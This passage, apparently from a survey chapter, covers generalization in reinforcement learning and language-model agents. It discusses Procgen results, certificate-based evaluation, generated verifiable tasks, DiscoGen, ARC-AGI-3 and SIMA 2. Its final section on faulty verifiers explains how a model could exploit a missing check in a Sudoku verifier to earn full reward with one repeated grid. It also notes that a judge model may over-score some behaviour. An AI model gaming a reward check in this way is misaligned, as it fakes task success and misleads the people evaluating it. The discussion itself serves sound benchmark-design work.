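| Entry | 200 training levels | Unlimited training levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI, winner of both prizes | 0.61 | 0.77 |
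| MSRL, second for generalization | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| The organizers' PPO baseline | 0.20 | 0.37 |

MSRL used ordinary PPO with a penalty on large weights and carefully tuned its settings, including the size of the network. It scored more than two and a half times as high as the baseline, which also used PPO. So when a new algorithm beats a poorly tuned PPO, the lead may come from better tuning. Almost all the leading teams tuned their settings, and Mohanty and colleagues list tuning among the main sources of improvement.

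The hidden games gave less protection in the final than in the second round, because their share of the score fell from half to a fifth (4 of 20 equally weighted games). The final scoring also used the best of three runs for each entry, which favours methods whose scores vary a lot.

### Measures other than return

*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed measure of generalization. The paper studies racing drones, for which returns on different tracks are not comparable and counting completed tracks ignores speed. It scores each completed track by how well the drone flew, gives failed tracks zero, and averages the scores. A drone that scores 0.5 on each of 8 tracks and fails 2 others would get 0.4.

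Such a score still doesn't show where an agent went wrong. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) proposes a method that checks every step. The paper uses families of similar tasks, such as driving a car to a goal without hitting an obstacle. From one task to the next, the start, the goal or both move by a fixed distance.

A planner supplies example routes for the first few tasks, including some that end in a collision. The researchers use them to train a neural network, called a certificate, that gives each state $s$ in task $i$ a number $C(s,i)$. Training pushes these numbers towards four conditions:

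- The number is zero or higher at every safe state on a route.
- It falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the car reaches the goal.
- It is higher at the goal of one task than at the start of the next.
- It is negative at every unsafe state.

A route that meets these conditions must succeed. For example, if the number starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.5 per step without going below zero, the car must reach the goal within 20 steps. It also can't hit anything on the way, because a collision would make the number negative.

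The researchers then ran trained agents on later tasks in each family and measured the percentage of steps that broke a condition. They compared standard algorithms, including PPO, with methods designed to generalize. In the car environment, agents trained on 5 tasks and were tested on 15 new ones. For two robot arms, agents trained on 4 tasks and were tested on 6 new ones. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

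In every experiment, algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. Most algorithms did badly when there was an obstacle, and in some runs more than 90% of steps were violations. Without obstacles, two of the methods designed to generalize, GenRL and VariBAD, consistently had few violations.

This agreement is partly built into the method, because a collision makes the agent fail the task and every step after it also counts as a violation. The guarantee of success covers only the example routes on which the certificate meets all four conditions. The certificate is a neural network that must itself generalize to new tasks, where it might flag a sensible detour that the planner never took. It also needs good example routes, which Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge may not be available in complex environments.

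The method's main advantage is that it can identify the steps where an agent stops making progress. The experiments compare only totals, so they don't show whether identifying those steps would help a researcher fix the agent.

### A reporting checklist

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers say exactly which environments they used for training and testing, and compare algorithms only on the test environments. Together with Keshari's recommendations and the statistical advice above, this gives a short list for anyone who reports a generalization score:

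- *Levels.* List the seeds and settings for training, tuning and testing, and keep the three sets separate.
- *Agent.* Test one fixed version of the trained network, chosen without looking at its test score.
- *Actions.* Say whether the agent samples its actions or takes the most probable one, and do the same on both sets of levels.
- *Scores.* Give the training and test returns as well as the gap, with any constants used to normalize them.
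- *Reference points.* Run a random agent on both sets of levels, and a blind agent if possible.
- *Runs.* Give the number of independent training runs, a confidence interval for the average and the spread between runs.
- *Analysis.* Choose the statistical tests before seeing the results, and correct for the number of games compared.

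## Generated tasks and worlds for language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far learned only from their own training levels. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Developers then often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a problem, and a program checks the answer and returns a reward.

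This training needs a large number of problems whose answers a program can check. Collecting them by hand is expensive, so researchers have begun to generate them from random seeds, as Procgen does with game levels.

### A Sudoku from seed to reward

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) builds each type of task from a text template, a problem generator and a verifier program that scores the answer. The generator takes a whole-number difficulty $d$ and draws the parameters $p$ of one problem. Putting $p$ into the template gives the text that the model reads. In the terms used for games, $p$ is the context.

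One of their tasks is Sudoku. In a four-by-four version, each row, each column and each two-by-two block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Suppose the seed is 17 and the difficulty is the number of empty cells. The program uses the seed to fill in a complete, valid grid, then empties four cells for difficulty 4:

$$\begin{array}{cc|cc} 1 & 2 & 3 & 4 \\ 3 & 4 & 1 & 2 \\ \hline \cdot & 1 & \cdot & 3 \\ \cdot & 3 & \cdot & 1 \end{array}$$

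The template adds the rules in words, and the model writes out a full grid. The original grid had 2 and 4 in the third row's gaps and 4 and 2 in the fourth row's, but swapping the two pairs also gives a valid grid. The verifier therefore checks whether the answer follows the rules instead of comparing it with the original. In this example, either solution earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The program never has to solve a Sudoku, so it can set puzzles that would take a computer far too long to solve.

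The text includes the goal and the whole puzzle, so the agent can see everything that affects the best answer. A policy that solved every Sudoku would be optimal on all of them, which satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality.

### Setting the difficulty

Generated text tasks usually have adjustable settings as well as a seed. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a library of more than 100 task generators with verifiers, on subjects from algebra to games. Some settings, such as the number of nodes in a graph, change the difficulty. Others change the problem's structure, or only its presentation, such as the names of variables.

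Harder settings lowered the scores of leading models from early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini lost 71.9 points on code tasks and 33.8 on graph tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 61.8 and 29.6. Stojanovski and colleagues suspect that the models were applying memorized solution templates. Harder problems would also lower the score of a model that reasons well, so the drop alone can't confirm this explanation.

Difficulty also matters in training, because a model can't learn which attempts at a problem were better if they all earn the same reward. Zeng and colleagues start each type of task at difficulty 0 and add the next level once the model solves at least 90% of problems at the current highest level. They compared this method with fixed difficulty ranges on sorting and multiplication. With only difficulties 0 and 1, the model soon solved everything and stopped learning. When the range was 0 to 100, only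 a small share of the problems were at a useful level. The adaptive method did better than both, including on types of task that the model had not trained on.

### Holding out whole generators

Changing the random seed of a Sudoku generator produces a new puzzle of the same kind. To test whether training also helps with other kinds of tasks, researchers keep some generators out of training and evaluate the agent on tasks from those generators.

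Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on one category of task at a time and tested it on others. The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent. ARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
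| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Most of the tested pairings showed gains, some of them large. Part of the improvement may come from learning to format answers so that the verifier can parse them, since training also rewarded correct formatting. The gains were smaller when the held-out task came from the same category as the training tasks, ranging from 2.0 points in cognition to 11.7 in algebra. In games, accuracy rose from zero to 3.3%, which is fewer than two problems in a test of 50.

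They also trained two models on generated mathematics and tested them on existing benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a similar-sized Llama model's score rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, both models gained half a point, within the margin of error.

Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 types of task and held out 50 at random. They trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the remaining types. Every model did better on the held-out types as the number of training types grew. The generator for a single type can supply unlimited problems, so the improvement came from the variety of tasks rather than the amount of data. The models needed more generators, rather than more levels as agents did in Procgen.

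Some of the 50 held-out types may closely resemble training types because they came from the same collection, so outside benchmarks are a stricter test. Zeng and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 training problems. Training it on all 400 generated types raised its average on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing with the original problems raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute.

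### Generated research projects

The same method can produce much longer tasks. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a program that generates machine-learning research projects for AI agents. A short settings file determines the research field, the parts of the code the agent has to write, the datasets it can experiment on and the datasets for the final test.

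In one DiscoGen project, a language-model agent writes the loss function and network of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It can try them on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *Freeway*. DiscoGen then tests the finished algorithm by using it to train new agents on Craftax and on a simulated robot arm. The language-model agent isn't told which environments will be in the test. Like the hidden games in the 2020 Procgen competition, the test measures whether a training method works in environments that weren't used to develop it.

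For a field with $m$ parts that the agent might write, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the code, the number of possible projects is

$$6b\,(2^m-1)\,(3^d-2^{d+1}+1).$$

The factor of 6 comes from three goals and two starting points, an empty file or a standard solution. The second factor counts the ways to choose at least one part. The third counts the ways to label each dataset as training, test or unused, with at least one for training and one for testing. Predicting greenhouse gases, with two parts, four datasets and one version, gives 6 × 3 × 50 = 900 projects.

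DiscoGen can generate about 99 billion projects, but 98% of them belong to one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning. The median field has fewer than 60,000. Many projects differ only in how they divide the same datasets, so the total is a poor measure of variety. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing a field first and then a project within it, so that the largest field doesn't dominate.

Three open-weight models were tested on DiscoBench, a fixed selection of projects. The most reliable, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced a working algorithm in 71.3% of attempts when it had to write one part and in 40.5% when it had to write every part. Some attempts failed because the agent had written code for the exact data sizes in its training datasets. Overall, the standard algorithms beat the agents'.

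In another experiment, a second language model rewrote DeepSeek's instructions 30 times, using results from 1 to 30 different projects. The table shows the resulting algorithms' Elo ratings on test datasets. As in chess, these ratings come from comparing entries in pairs.

| Projects used for tuning | New projects in the same fields | Projects in held-out fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
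| 10 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

Ratings on hidden datasets rose with the number of projects, just as Procgen scores rose with the number of levels. The evidence is weaker for held-out fields, where the confidence intervals for 1 and 30 projects overlap. Ratings on the datasets that the agents could experiment on showed no such trend, so it would not have been visible without the hidden datasets.

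### Games without instructions

Some game benchmarks for language models reveal most of the hidden context. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) uses 118 two-dimensional games written in a language that programs can use to generate more games and levels. The prompt explains the rules and the goal in plain language, and the model chooses each move based only on the current step.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark whose prompt tells the model to win a game but not how the game works or what counts as winning. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. Designers made the games by hand, so there are only 135, but they tried to make each one different from the others and from existing video games. The 25 public games are demonstrations. Official scores come from private games, which are harder and have mostly different mechanics.

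If a person completes a level in $h$ actions and the model completes it in $a$, the model scores $(h/a)^2$, with a cap on the score when the model takes fewer actions than the person. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. This helps to separate understanding a new level from searching it, because a long search lowers the score even if it succeeds.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10 and 100% for GPT-6.2 on November 17.

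Memory has a large effect on these scores because an agent that has to discover the rules must also remember what it has tried. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Its best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same kind of change raised the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Each score therefore reflects both the model and its software, and comparisons are fair only if both are known.

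ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization. It also points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

NetHack is a different test because the rules stay the same while the dungeon changes. *BALROG* (2024) includes NetHack in a suite of six environments and found that models at the time were very far from solving the game. According to Epoch AI, the suite scores NetHack progress by the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the model reaches. *PRO-LONG* (2026) tests the same agent on NetHack and ARC-AGI-3, so it covers both new layouts and new rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests whether what an agent learns in one instance of an unfamiliar game helps it in another instance.

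### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar worlds

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent of the same name that plays 3D video games. The agent is a version of the Gemini language model trained further on recordings of people playing and then with reinforcement learning. It sees the screen, receives written instructions such as "Gather wood", and controls the game with a keyboard and mouse.

The researchers held out two games completely. In *Minecraft*, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once on 26 of 50 types of task, while its predecessor succeeded on two. In *ASKA*, a Viking survival game, SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than 10 percentage points. Both games are hard for beginners. On their first attempt, people who had never played them succeeded at about 19% of sampled *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of sampled *ASKA* tasks.

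General knowledge from pretraining was not enough to play the games well. Without training on games, two Gemini models succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in SIMA 2's training environments.

The researchers also put SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3, a network that generates an interactive scene from a description or a picture. These worlds looked like photographs of real places, while the agent's training environments were all games and simulators. SIMA 2 could find its way to places the researchers named. Their examples show that such transfer is possible, but they give no success rate, so its reliability is unknown.

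### Tasks the model may already know

A researcher using Procgen knows exactly which levels an agent has seen, but a language model's pretraining data may have covered the whole family of tasks, including explanations of how to solve them. If so, a model tested on a new seed can't have memorized the answer, but it may still be using a method it memorized.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from the earlier ARC puzzles. Testers gave grids of numbers to Google's Gemini 3 without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is strong evidence that its training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

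Keeping test puzzles private offers no protection if they resemble the public ones too closely. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on millions of them. The training set may then contain so many puzzles close to those in the test that the model hardly has to adapt to anything new. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with its earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it, so it made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones. Keeping these games private prevents a model from memorizing their solutions, but the model could still benefit from training on invented games in the same format.

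People can also overfit the software around a model. The foundation hired researchers to write software for three of the public games and then tried it on the rest. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the score was 0% with or without it. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying people's moves, much as the Brute replayed its best run on Atari.

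The SIMA 2 researchers chose test games that differed in their likely overlap with Gemini's pretraining data. They picked *Minecraft* because the data probably included a great deal about it, and *ASKA* because it came out only in 2024. Goldie and colleagues expect that DiscoBench will also end up in training data, now that it is public. They plan a private version with datasets they have not named.

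### Faulty verifiers

The rules of a game usually determine the reward, but a generated text task depends on a separate verifier, and a model can learn to exploit any mistake in it. The Sudoku verifier, for example, must check that the 12 given numbers are unchanged. Without that check, a model could submit the same valid grid for every puzzle and always earn the full reward.

Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write new types of task. The results needed human correction because the instructions could be ambiguous, the generators didn't reliably produce valid and varied problems, and the verifiers couldn't handle all the ways a model might write its answer. The researchers wrote all 400 types by hand instead.

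DiscoGen restores every file the agent was not supposed to change before the final test. The ARC-AGI-3 designers ran random agents for up to a million steps and generally required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. A game's first level could be easier, and random play solves one such level once in 355 attempts. The benchmark's cap on each level's score also limits how much a model can gain from an unintended shortcut.

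Researchers can rarely read the internal state of a commercial video game, so many of SIMA 2's tests check for certain words on the screen. An agent could trigger such a test by accident, so the SIMA 2 researchers made some tests stricter by requiring the words to stay visible for several seconds or by limiting what the agent could do after finishing. These and other changes made the tests harder, and the older agent's scores fell.

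No such text is available for many tasks, so the researchers also used Gemini as a judge. Gemini scored videos of SIMA 2's attempts at tasks in *ASKA* from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. SIMA 2's scores on a fixed set of tasks rose steadily, in some cases above those of human players. The researchers had adjusted Gemini's instructions to match human preferences on a small set of videos. But they used Gemini's scores both to train SIMA 2 and to measure its progress, so some of the rise could come from behaviour that Gemini scores too highly.
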